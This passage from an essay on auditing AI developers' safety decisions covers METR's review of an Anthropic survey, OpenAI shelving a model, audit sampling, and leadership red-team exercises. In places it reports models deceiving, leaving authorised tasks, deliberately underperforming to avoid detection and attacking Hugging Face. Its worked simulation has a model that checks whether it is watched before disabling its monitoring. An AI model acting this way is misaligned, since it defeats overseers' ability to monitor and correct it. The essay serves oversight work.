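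Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR would have reported that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up and one did not answer. It also thought the survey's wording could have nudged people towards low answers, since one heading was about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

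METR agreed that the risk was very low because it had tested the model itself and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. The months of public use can't have been among Anthropic's reasons for releasing the model, since they came after the release.

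METR wrote two versions of its May review, as it had in March when Anthropic revised a report on the risk of sabotage by the same model (METR, 2026). In the original, METR assessed Anthropic's report as it stood on April 27 and rated the miscounted answer a significant issue. In the updated version, it assumed that Anthropic would correct the count and add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements, so it dropped both complaints. The verdict is the same in both. METR recommends the original, which is the right version for judging the decision because a correction made in the spring can't change what Anthropic's leaders relied on in February.

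METR graded the main claims on whether the analysis was rigorous, whether the information was adequate and whether METR agreed. It did not grade whether Anthropic's leaders had relied on the survey. They might have decided from using the model every day, and run the survey because they needed something to document. That wouldn't be sinister, but a better survey might then not have changed the decision. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises a similar suspicion about a later AI model. It suggests that Anthropic may be making decisions with an unpublished and much less cautious model of how AI speeds up research, and asks the company to publish its reasoning or let outsiders review it privately.

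### How courts test an agency's reasons

American courts reviewing a government agency's decision have to consider its reasons separately from the decision itself. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares while it was reorganising, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them convert those shares on the same terms as other investors. The commission based its refusal on earlier court rulings about managers' duties. The Supreme Court found that those rulings did not support the refusal, and it would not uphold the order on grounds the commission hadn't given. The commission reconsidered and reached the same result for reasons drawn from its own experience of reorganisations, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

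The rule stops an agency's lawyers from defending a decision with better reasons they thought up after somebody sued, even though here it added four years of argument and the result was the same. An auditor of an AI developer should likewise grade the reasons in the decision record and list any later ones separately.

The review in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is closer to what an auditor would do. Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, decided to add a question about citizenship to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal records showed that he had started work on the question about a week after taking office, but they contained no hint that he was considering voting rights at the time. His policy director, who did not know why Ross wanted the question, saw it as his job to "find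 the best rationale". Ross's staff tried to get two other offices to request the data before they approached the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers.

The Court held that the evidence could justify asking about citizenship, but by five votes to four it found that the stated reason seemed contrived and sent the decision back. The administration then dropped the question. The Court also accepted that officials may have unstated motives alongside their stated ones, and that judges should not normally investigate officials' thinking without strong signs of bad faith. An AI developer's auditor wouldn't need to meet that standard, because the developer would have agreed to the inquiry in its contract. But the four dissenting votes show that people can read the same file and disagree about motive.

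### The audit procedure

An auditor can test a developer's reasons in seven steps:

1. List the claims. "We restarted the tests because we had fixed every flaw we knew of" contains at least three: that responders knew of certain flaws, that they had fixed all of them, and that the repairs were why the tests resumed.
2. Trace each claim to evidence. The auditor finds the document behind the claim and checks that the decider had seen it. A report that nobody opened can't have been a reason.
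3. Check the dates. People can honestly explain a decision afterwards, but an explanation written later is weaker evidence. The auditor should also note whether the developer chose its criteria before or after it saw the results.
4. Compare similar decisions. If the developer delayed one model over a failed test and released another that had failed it just as badly, the test can't be the whole explanation.
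5. Look for the result that would have changed the outcome. The auditor asks each decider what it would have been, and then searches the logs for it. If such a result turned up, the auditor finds out what people did with it. In Anthropic's survey, five people gave unwelcome answers and Anthropic queried only those. Even with good intentions, checking only the unwelcome answers pushes the count in one direction.
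6. Interview people separately. Each person explains the decision before seeing the documents or hearing what colleagues said. Small differences are normal, while identical phrases may mean that people have rehearsed.
7. Grade the mismatch, using a scale such as the one below.

| Grade | What the auditor found |
|---|---|
| Matched | The decider had the evidence, the evidence supported the decision, and a different result would have changed it |
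| Incomplete | The stated reason was real, but the developer left out another that also mattered |
| Unsupported | The decider sincerely relied on the evidence, but it was too weak |
| Contrived | Somebody supplied the reason after the decision, or the decider would have ignored evidence against it |
| Undetermined | Records are missing, or they fit more than one account |

By this scale, Ross's reason was contrived and Anthropic's survey was unsupported, assuming that its leaders really did rely on it.

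Financial auditors refine the comparison step by looking for bias across many judgements. Many figures in a company's accounts are estimates, such as how many of a bank's loans will fail, and any number within a range may be reasonable. Under American auditing standards, auditors check whether estimates that are each reasonable all lean in the direction that suits management. Auditors also review the previous year's important estimates for bias in management's assumptions. An AI developer makes similar judgements about risk thresholds. Suppose it faced eight close calls and decided all of them in favour of release. If each could equally well have gone either way, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. But the calls aren't coin tosses, and all eight models may have been safe, so a run like this is only a reason for the auditor to read those decisions more carefully.

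Interviews can also support a claim that a developer can't document in public. Anthropic interviewed the people involved in an earlier jump in the abilities of its Mythos Preview model, then attributed the jump to human research rather than to help from AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's admission that the interviews were its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". An auditor could repeat the interviews and report whether the accounts agreed, without revealing the research.

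### Anthropic's factor of two

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR saw the private version, which was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the differences. The private report's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

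The number two matters because Anthropic's own policy uses it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the policy's threshold, which Anthropic passes when its models' overall abilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold. METR's reviewers were more cautious. They found it plausible that the models of July 15 had passed it, and they agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

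To measure the speed-up, METR then spent 11 weeks studying internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. In November it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. But the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other developers' models.

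With that much uncertainty, a best guess just under two was defensible in August, but the public sentence should have included the doubt. Nobody outside Anthropic knows why it didn't. Someone may have cut a caveat to save space, or may not have wanted to announce that the company was close to its own threshold. An auditor with the drafts could find out who made the change and what they said about it at the time.

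The auditor should also compare what a company tells different readers. Cotra notes that in early November, Anthropic told investors in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Three months of progress may fully explain the stronger wording. But a company has reasons to play down a risk in a safety report and to disclose it fully in a prospectus, because investors can sue over omissions from a prospectus.

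Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). There are innocent reasons to change a threshold, and METR's criticism of the February survey was arguably one of them. An auditor should apply both thresholds to the same models and report whether the change affected the result.

Access to the private evidence made these comparisons possible. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Reviewers who have only the report can test its argument but can't check it against messages or raw data. Readers of METR's November assessment can check even less because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy,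 acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Auditors should test cautious decisions the same way as risky ones. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28, 2026, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

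Jain's explanation is plausible. A delay costs money, and OpenAI had good reason to worry about disobedient models two months after the Hugging Face attack. But a model that ignores the limits of its task is also a bad product, so a company with no interest in safety might have shelved it too. The White House published its accord the next day, and OpenAI may have liked the publicity. Neither possibility is evidence against the explanation, but an auditor would have to check both.

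OpenAI made several similar decisions in the preceding weeks:

- On August 7 it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).
- On September 1, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that the model did meet the critical threshold.
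- On September 3 it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions as part of the case for release.

OpenAI also disclosed at the release that Astra's written reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model sometimes avoided detection in adversarial tests by deliberately underperforming. On September 22, OpenAI (2026) noted in the model's safety documentation that it had updated some alignment tests, and it added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions.

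An auditor would therefore want to know whether GPT-6 Astra would have passed the standard that GPT-6.1 failed. If it would have, OpenAI's explanation fits the decision well. If not, either OpenAI raised its standard during September or the decision had some other cause. A higher standard would be welcome, and OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. But raising the standard would be a different reason from the new model being worse than the old one.

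To settle this, the auditor would request:

- the old and new alignment tests, with the date on which someone set each passing mark
- a log of every run on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor that OpenAI released in November
- the recommendation to the decision-makers, with its drafts and any dissent
- the October launch plan, sales forecasts and computing budget
- the decision-makers' messages from the preceding weeks
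- records of who went on using GPT-6.1 inside OpenAI.

The last item matters because shelving a release doesn't stop staff from using the model, and the Hugging Face attack came from a model OpenAI never meant to release.

The public reports don't give GPT-6.1's scores, the size of the shortfall or the name of the person who made the decision. They also don't show whether the passing mark was set before the results came in. OpenAI has also been criticized over the timing of its safety rules. Its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, called for a further update before any model reached a critical level. Not For Private Gain complains that the company rated Astra critical without first making that update, and so had to improvise its safeguards. OpenAI had said in August that it would revise the framework. The public evidence doesn't establish whether the stated reason for shelving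 GPT-6.1 is true, though it is more likely true than not.

### OpenAI's duty to consider only its mission

OpenAI could break a commitment to two states by making a safety or security decision for the wrong reason. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions. The one that Not For Private Gain considers most important requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can also require safeguards or halt a release.

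The duty concerns motives, so a list of the directors' decisions can't show whether they complied. Not For Private Gain argues that the Hugging Face attack puts compliance in doubt, citing the restart on July 7 and OpenAI's admission that its monitors of models' reasoning did not run on the tests involved. In OpenAI's favour, Zico Kolter testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its power to delay models, and the company says the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack. Neither side's evidence settles whether the directors complied. The duty applies to directors, and nothing public shows that any director took part in the restart or knew of it.

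An auditor would first have to establish which decisions the duty covers. OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a safety and security decision. Spending less on monitoring, for example, could be a safety decision or a budget decision, and a company that wanted to consider profit could call it a budget decision. The auditor should find out who classified each decision, and when.

The breadth of the mission is a harder problem, because almost any commercial reason can be reworded to fit it. A director could sincerely believe that an early release benefits humanity because the revenue pays for safety research, or because a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead. The auditor could ask whether the directors would have made the same choice if a delay had cost the company nothing. Board papers would help answer this. Directors who received a revenue forecast alongside a safety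 recommendation will find it hard to show that they ignored the forecast, so OpenAI should keep such forecasts out of those papers.

The boards' structure adds to the suspicion. Every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sits on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain. The agreements required a second nonprofit-only director within a year of the restructuring, and OpenAI had not named one by September. Two recently appointed directors run companies that are OpenAI customers. The Safety and Security Committee has only part-time members and no publicly known staff of its own. These facts make an outside test of the directors' reasons more valuable, though they don't prove that any director considered profit.

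### How many decisions to read

The full procedure might take weeks for one decision, so an auditor can't apply it to everything. Suppose a developer makes 40 important decisions a year, and the stated reasons for 4 of them don't match the decision. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the four, the auditor has to read at least 21 decisions chosen at random. If only 2 of the 40 are mismatched, a sample of 10 has a 44 percent chance of including at least one, and a 95 percent chance requires reading 31.

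These figures assume that the auditor recognises every mismatch. If the auditor recognises only half, the chance of catching at least one of four mismatches by sampling 21 files drops from 96 to 71 percent. Reading fewer files more carefully may then be a better use of the time.

Random sampling also gives every decision the same chance of being read, although one false reason behind a dangerous release matters more than several behind routine updates. The auditor should therefore read every high-stakes decision and sample the rest. Suppose 12 of the 40 decisions are high-stakes, and the auditor reads those plus a random 10 of the other 28. If the only mismatch is among the 12, the auditor is certain to read it, whereas a random 22 of the 40 would include it only 55 percent of the time. This weakens the check on routine decisions, but the trade seems worthwhile. If all four mismatches are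 among the routine decisions, the auditor still has an 85 percent chance of reading at least one, compared with 97 percent under purely random sampling.

The auditor, rather than the developer, should decide which decisions are high-stakes. The people who restarted a test on July 7 may have seen it as routine.

### Internal audit

A developer's own auditors could do much of this reading. Internal auditors are staff or contractors who check a company's controls and report directly to its board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance, meaning who can approve, override or escalate a decision. They rate governance audits as the cheapest and least disruptive, and their findings as valid for the longest. They also found little evidence that outside or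 internal assurance at the leading developers covers governance.

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers a reason to start internal audits. Signatories must make their board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance that they manage systemic risks adequately, and internal audits would be one way to provide that assurance. They would also suit the pace of model releases. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual outside audit would cover about three releases at once, some of them many months old. An internal auditor can secure the drafts and interview people within days.

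But internal auditors depend on the company for their careers, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders. Reporting to the board doesn't help much when the board made the decision. Gomez and colleagues favour combining a chief auditor on staff with outside specialists. To test motives, the internal team could grade all 40 decisions, while the independent auditor reads the high-stakes ones and regrades a random sample of the others without seeing the internal grades. If the internal grades were consistently more lenient, the board could judge how far to trust the grades the independent auditor hadn't checked.

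### Mixed motives, bad memories and missing records

Many decisions have no single reason. Five executives may approve a release for five different, honest reasons. Asking what would have changed the outcome helps, but it fails when two reasons were each sufficient. Suppose either GPT-6.1's deception or its weakness as a product would have been enough for OpenAI to shelve it. The company would then have shelved the model even without the deception, although Jain's explanation was sincere and true. The right grade for that explanation is "incomplete", because calling it "contrived" would accuse honest people of lying.

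Memory makes this worse, because people who know how a decision turned out tend to remember having expected it, and most can't reliably say which of several considerations decided the matter. Developers could reduce the problem with little effort by asking each decision-maker to write two sentences on the day of the decision, without consulting colleagues, giving their main reason and what would change their mind. The company would seal the notes until an auditor asked for them. Even then, people may write down a reason they would like to have had instead of their actual one.

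Leaders who expect an audit may also write less. They could decide by phone and then write a tidy record for the auditor. A rule that treats a missing record as a finding in itself would discourage this, and the auditor can check whether executives sent fewer messages after audits began. Junior staff often remember instructions that nobody wrote down. But a few executives who agree on a story in person can probably defeat the procedure. METR made a similar concession after its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and it said its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

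Executives can't entirely avoid putting their decisions in writing, because hundreds of people carry out a large training run or release and need to know what the company decided. The instructions those people receive and the questions they send back are much harder to tidy up than board minutes.

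## Testing leaders' judgement with red-team exercises

A red-team exercise for leaders gives executives a new problem or a determined critic, and observers record what they do. Executives who could agree on a story for an auditor would find it much harder to fake good judgement about a problem they had never seen.

People who red-team a model look for inputs that make it misbehave. They can repeat an attack thousands of times, and engineers can retrain the model afterwards. A red-team exercise for leaders tests how a few people weigh evidence, handle pressure and treat someone who disagrees with them. Nobody can repeat it under the same conditions, because the leaders remember the last one, but it can expose faults that no test of a model would find. For example, a rehearsal at OpenAI in June might have shown that news like the discovery of the agents' message board could fail to reach the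 leaders.

Four formats cover most needs:

| Format | Time it takes | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | An hour or two of a meeting | Everyone agrees, and the decision can't wait |
| Rival team | Several weeks | People could read the evidence in different ways, for example on whether a model has crossed a risk threshold |
| Premortem | Half a day | The leaders have a plan but can still change it |
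| Timed simulation | A day for the executives, and weeks of preparation | The company wants to know how its leaders behave under pressure |

### Devil's advocates

A day or two before a meeting, the chair gives one person the proposal and its evidence. That person writes the strongest case against the proposal, says what the company should do instead, and presents both before any senior executive has spoken. The people behind the proposal answer each point. The group then keeps or revises the plan, and someone notes which objections changed anything.

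Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan tested the method in 1986 on small groups of business students who analysed a company's problems. Some groups used a devil's advocate. Others used dialectical inquiry, in which part of the group builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions and the two sides debate. The rest looked for a consensus. Judges gave higher ratings to the work of the groups that argued, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied.

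*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) found the same trade-off among middle managers. Those who argued made better decisions and re-examined their own assumptions more, but accepted the group's decision less readily. With practice, the groups made better decisions in less time and members liked the methods more, so one uncomfortable meeting isn't a good reason for a developer to abandon the exercises.

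The lower satisfaction may also depend on the task. *The Boundaries Extended* (Chanin and Simko, 1991) repeated the 1986 design with a computer business game, using 16 groups of students and 8 of managers. These participants preferred the methods that involved conflict. The groups using dialectical inquiry invested the most in factories and research. Chanin and Simko count this as better long-term planning, although in a real company it could be overspending.

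Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments found a clearer benefit from devil's advocates than from dialectical inquiry, in which people debate rival plans. A later review of 52 studies, *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reports that experiments favour the devil's advocate while case studies of organisations favour dialectical inquiry. A developer could reasonably use either method.

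Someone who really disagrees works better than someone playing a part. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups that had an assigned devil's advocate. Members of the second kind of group either knew the advocate agreed with the assigned position, knew the advocate disagreed with it, or didn't know the advocate's real opinion. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups in all three of these conditions. Even an advocate who was known to believe the assigned argument did worse, so assigning the role seems to make the dissent less effective. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people facing a devil's advocate mostly thought of further arguments for their original view, which may be one reason.

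In a study of 201 employees and managers, *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) similarly found that groups of three tended to look for information that supported the option they already preferred, and that including someone who preferred a different option reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

Real disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate can also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups of three divided money between two alternatives over several rounds. Groups whose members disagreed at the start and who also used a devil's advocate became less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option. A formal role may give members enough time to discuss a real disagreement.

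Before assigning someone to object, a chair should find out whether anybody already does, for example by checking the developer's formal channel for dissent. In the invented record for Model M, a safety researcher wanted a larger trial. The committee would have learned more from an hour with that researcher than from a colleague pretending to share the researcher's view.

Experiments on student groups can show whether a procedure changes how people search for information or how many objections they think of. Experiments on managers mostly have similar results. But participants in a laboratory can't fire each other, and none of them owns shares whose value depends on the answer. According to the review of 52 studies, leadership plays a clear part in the case studies but is missing from the experiments. Experiments of this kind therefore can't show whether a chief executive would delay a profitable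 release because a devil's advocate made a good point.

### Rival teams

In a rival-team exercise, someone outside both teams writes the question and gives each team the same evidence on the same day. Each member writes down an estimate before reading the evidence. The teams work separately, then write their conclusions, their assumptions and the findings that would change their minds. They then meet to work out what each disagreement depends on. Finally, the leaders decide and explain which parts of each report they accepted.

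The American intelligence agencies tried a version of this in 1976, on Soviet nuclear weapons. A presidential advisory board thought the agencies' official estimates understated Soviet progress and asked for outsiders to examine the same data. George Bush, then head of the CIA, agreed. Of the three outside groups, known together as Team B, two studied technical questions and the third studied Soviet objectives.

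The technical groups did well. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), they had real give-and-take with the government's analysts. The group on Soviet objectives did much worse. Members of the advisory board had taken an active part in choosing the outsiders, and the committee concluded that this group's composition had "predetermined" the outcome. The group's job was to write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate, but it spent much of its effort criticising estimates from earlier years. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate opponents. Someone then leaked a one-sided version to the press.

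Team B also had too little time, at most twelve weeks. Its members acknowledged in their report, which the CIA has since released, that this was not enough and that their work had flaws.

Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with exposing errors such as mirror-imaging (assuming that an adversary thinks as you do) and studying each Soviet weapon in isolation. The Senate committee also accepted some of Team B's criticisms, but did not try to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. In a separate opinion, Senator Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimates bleaker.

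Hart and the defenders could both be right, because people with an agenda can find real errors. Leaders should answer each criticism on its merits, but they can't treat a team picked for its opinion as an independent check. Suppose all five members of a rival team start out 90 percent sure that a model has crossed a risk threshold, and finish 90 percent sure. The leaders have learned what those five people thought, but very little about the model. If the five had started at different points between 20 and 90 percent and all finished near 80, the evidence would have changed at least one member's mind.

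The Senate committee wanted later panels to represent a broad range of views and to be supervised more closely. At an AI developer, neither the executives nor their fiercest critics should choose the rival team. The body that appoints the auditor could choose it and include people who start with different estimates. That body should also keep the team to the original question and match the two sides in seniority, because a famous scientist will usually win a debate against a second-year engineer, whoever is right.

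### Premortems

In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. Collins's *The premortem* sets out the usual steps, which come from a 2007 article by the psychologist Gary Klein. A leader describes the plan and announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person independently writes down possible reasons. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until every reason has been listed, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. For a release, the leader might say, "It is April. We launched Model M in March and had to withdraw it after three weeks. What happened?"

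EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a guide by contractors at American nuclear sites, describes a team that includes a "wild card", an experienced person with no connection to the project. At the end, each member puts a sticky note on each of the three risks that worry them most, which gives the team a quick ranking.

In a 1989 experiment, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington asked some people to explain an event that had certainly happened and others to explain one that might happen. Those who treated the event as certain gave about 30 percent more reasons, but the researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. People often cite the figure as evidence that premortems make them 30 percent better at predicting problems. Collins points out that Klein's article described the result as a 30 percent improvement in the ability to "correctly identify" reasons.

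Later experiments give better support. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing its pros and cons. But the plan might have deserved more confidence, so this result doesn't show that their judgement improved. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) came closer to measuring judgement. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics scored the answers without knowing which method each team had used. Teams that ran a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. They were also better at finding the unexpected problems that had occurred in the real project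 the task was based on.

In records from one nuclear site, EFCOG counted 1,232 risks from 39 premortems, each of which took only about three hours. Premortems supplied 313 of the 425 risks (74 percent) that projects later recorded in their registers. That share overstates their advantage over other methods, because the premortem came first and could collect the obvious risks. EFCOG also didn't measure whether the projects went better.

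Finding a risk doesn't mean anyone will act on it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams during year-long projects. On average, each team thought of about 18 possible reasons for failure and 17 remedies. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, yet few teams simplified their games.

Premortems can also give people excuses. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports studies in which 2,345 participants predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure reduced their overconfidence but led them to blame causes outside their control, such as luck, and they were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. An executive might likewise blame a future failure on hackers, a regulator or a reckless competitor. A developer can correct for this by asking each person for at least two reasons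 for the imagined failure that begin with "we decided". The leaders should also finish the exercise with one change to the plan or a written explanation of why they made none.

Executives who can't find a free half-day together can write their premortems separately. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found no significant difference between groups and individuals in how much a premortem reduced their confidence, although a study of 43 students could easily have missed a difference.

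### Timed simulations

In a timed simulation, the executives play themselves and respond to invented events. Beforehand, the controllers who run it write the scenario, set the scoring, and decide what each test or phone call would reveal if an executive asked for it. On the day, they deliver news at set times and use the prepared file to answer requests while observers take notes. Everyone discusses the results before going home.

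A simulation is worth little if the controllers protect the plan they are supposed to test. In 2002 the US military held Millennium Challenge, a huge wargame to assess a new approach it called rapid decisive operations. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, or "Red", force. His memo, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Department of Defense, 2002), lists the constraints on Red and rates how much each one damaged the assessment. The government partly declassified the memo in 2024.

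Red attacked the American, or "Blue", fleet with aircraft, missiles and boats. A retired naval officer judged that the attack had put major warships and four amphibious ships out of action. The controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. By Van Riper's account, they had started from the ships that Blue needed to continue and decided the losses to fit.

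The controllers intervened more as the game went on. They had told Red at the start not to launch major attacks at night. From July 29, the exercise director gave orders to Red's forces without going through Van Riper. When Blue couldn't gather enough strength to take four islands, the controllers had Red surrender two of them. When Blue couldn't find Red's commander in the simulation, they scripted his location each day until his planned death on August 9. Van Riper calculated that Blue had fired 67 more missile interceptors than could have existed.

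The organisers had practical reasons for much of this. They had too few people to run the game at night, and real troops were taking part in live events on fixed dates. Stopping after the first attack would have wasted that preparation. The memo is also one man's account, and the controllers had overruled him repeatedly. Even if every intervention was sensible, Van Riper's conclusion still follows, because a scripted victory can't show that a plan works. The organisers could have restored the ships, continued the training, and recorded that Blue had lost the first battle.

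Another problem was that the exercise's analysis plan defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the new approach. This definition did not include abandoning the approach, so almost any result the organisers were likely to report would have counted as a success.

At an AI developer, the controllers should therefore not report to the executives they are testing. The executives should be able to stop the exercise for a real emergency, but not to change the scenario or the scoring. Controllers will sometimes have to intervene, and Van Riper's memo is a good model for recording it. For each change, they should write down who asked for it, why, and which conclusions it rules out. Whoever plays the opposition should be able to add objections to the final report without anyone's approval.

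### A worked example

Suppose Model N is due for release in ten days. Company policy forbids the release if the model tries to switch off its monitoring in more than 5 percent of test runs. The controllers have recorded the true rate, 8 percent, in a sealed file, along with the result of every further test the executives might order. Five executives take part. Each simulated day lasts 40 minutes, so the exercise takes one long working day.

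| Day | What happens | What the executives do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The model tries to switch off its monitoring in 3 of 40 runs. A fault in the test software may have affected two of the three | Ask the test team for its opinion, but order no more runs |
| 4 | A rival launches a similar model, and two large customers ask when Model N will be ready | Promise the customers that the date will not change |
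| 6 | An engineer warns a product manager that in all three runs the model first checked whether anyone was watching | Nothing, because the manager does not pass on the message |
| 8 | The engineer's warning reaches the executives | Order 1,000 more runs, which take three days |
| 9 | No news | Vote 3 to 2 to release the model on day 10 to 1 percent of customers, and to withdraw it if the rate turns out to be above 5 percent |
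| 11 | The model tries to switch off its monitoring in 81 of the 1,000 runs | Withdraw the model within the hour |

The result on day 2 is ambiguous. Three in 40 is 7.5 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 20 percent. Another 1,000 runs would settle the question unless the true rate were very close to 5 percent. If the executives had ordered them on day 2, they would have had the answer on day 5 without delaying the launch, and would not have had to choose between safety and speed.

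The controllers cast an engineer who had read the scenario and sincerely thought the release should wait, because Nemeth and colleagues found that sincere dissent works better than role-played dissent. The controllers also deliberately sent the warning to a product manager, because most real warnings start with someone junior and the exercise should test whether they reach senior leaders.

Observers keep the messages, a log of who opened which document, and a recording of each meeting. At several points, each executive also privately writes down their vote and their estimate of the chance that the true rate is above 5 percent. Suppose the median estimate falls from 60 percent to 40 percent when the executives hear of the rival's launch. The launch makes a delay more expensive, but it isn't evidence of how Model N behaves, so the drop suggests that commercial pressure changed how the executives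 read the test result. An executive who still put the chance at 60 percent and voted to release anyway would at least be making the trade-off knowingly.

The controllers score the executives on five criteria, which they fixed before the exercise, with up to 2 points for each:

| Criterion | What happened | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Order a test that can settle an unclear result before the release date | They ordered it one day too late | 1 |
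| Keep estimates of danger within 10 points when only commercial news arrives | The median fell by 20 points | 0 |
| Hear a serious warning within a day, and respond to it | It took two days, but they responded at once | 1 |
| Follow the company's release rule | They released the model without knowing whether it complied | 0 |
| Carry out a reversal they committed to in advance | They withdrew the model within the hour | 2 |

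The total is 4 out of 10. A company could score 8 while breaking its own release rule, so the controllers should report that row separately as a pass or fail.

The criteria don't reward delay for its own sake. If waiting were always the right answer, executives would quickly learn to wait in exercises and carry on as before at work. The next scenario could start with the same 3 runs in 40 but have a true rate of 3 percent in the sealed file, so that testing promptly would let the company release on time. The controllers could also run the original scenario with the executives' deputies and leave out the rival's launch. If the deputies followed the release rule and the executives broke it, competition might be the reason, although two groups would be too few to prove it.

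Executives, like some models, probably behave better when they know they are being tested, so a bad score is more informative than a good one. Starting the exercise without notice and sending the invented news through the company's normal channels would help make the results more realistic, as long as every message is labelled so that nobody mistakes it for a real emergency.

### Who receives the result, and who must answer it

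The executives should see their scores the same day, while they still remember why they acted as they did. The auditor and the board's safety committee should get the record within a week, but the private notes should go only to the auditor, who reports the group's figures. Executives who expect directors to read their estimates will write down numbers that look responsible. If the directors normally help decide on releases, they should also take part in the exercise, and the body that appointed the auditor should receive the scores in their place.

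The chief executive should then have 30 days to answer every criterion on which the leaders lost points. For each one, the chief executive should either name a change, the person responsible and a date, or explain why the company will change nothing. After the Model N exercise, the company might decide that any unclear result near a threshold automatically leads to more runs, and that engineers can send safety warnings straight to the executives. It might reasonably refuse to ban limited releases if it can explain how they fit its own rule.

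A written promise doesn't mean that anything has improved, as the game developers showed by keeping their complicated designs. Six months later, the controllers should run a different scenario, give another junior employee a warning and time how long the warning takes to reach the executives.

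## Publishing the findings and making the developer answer them

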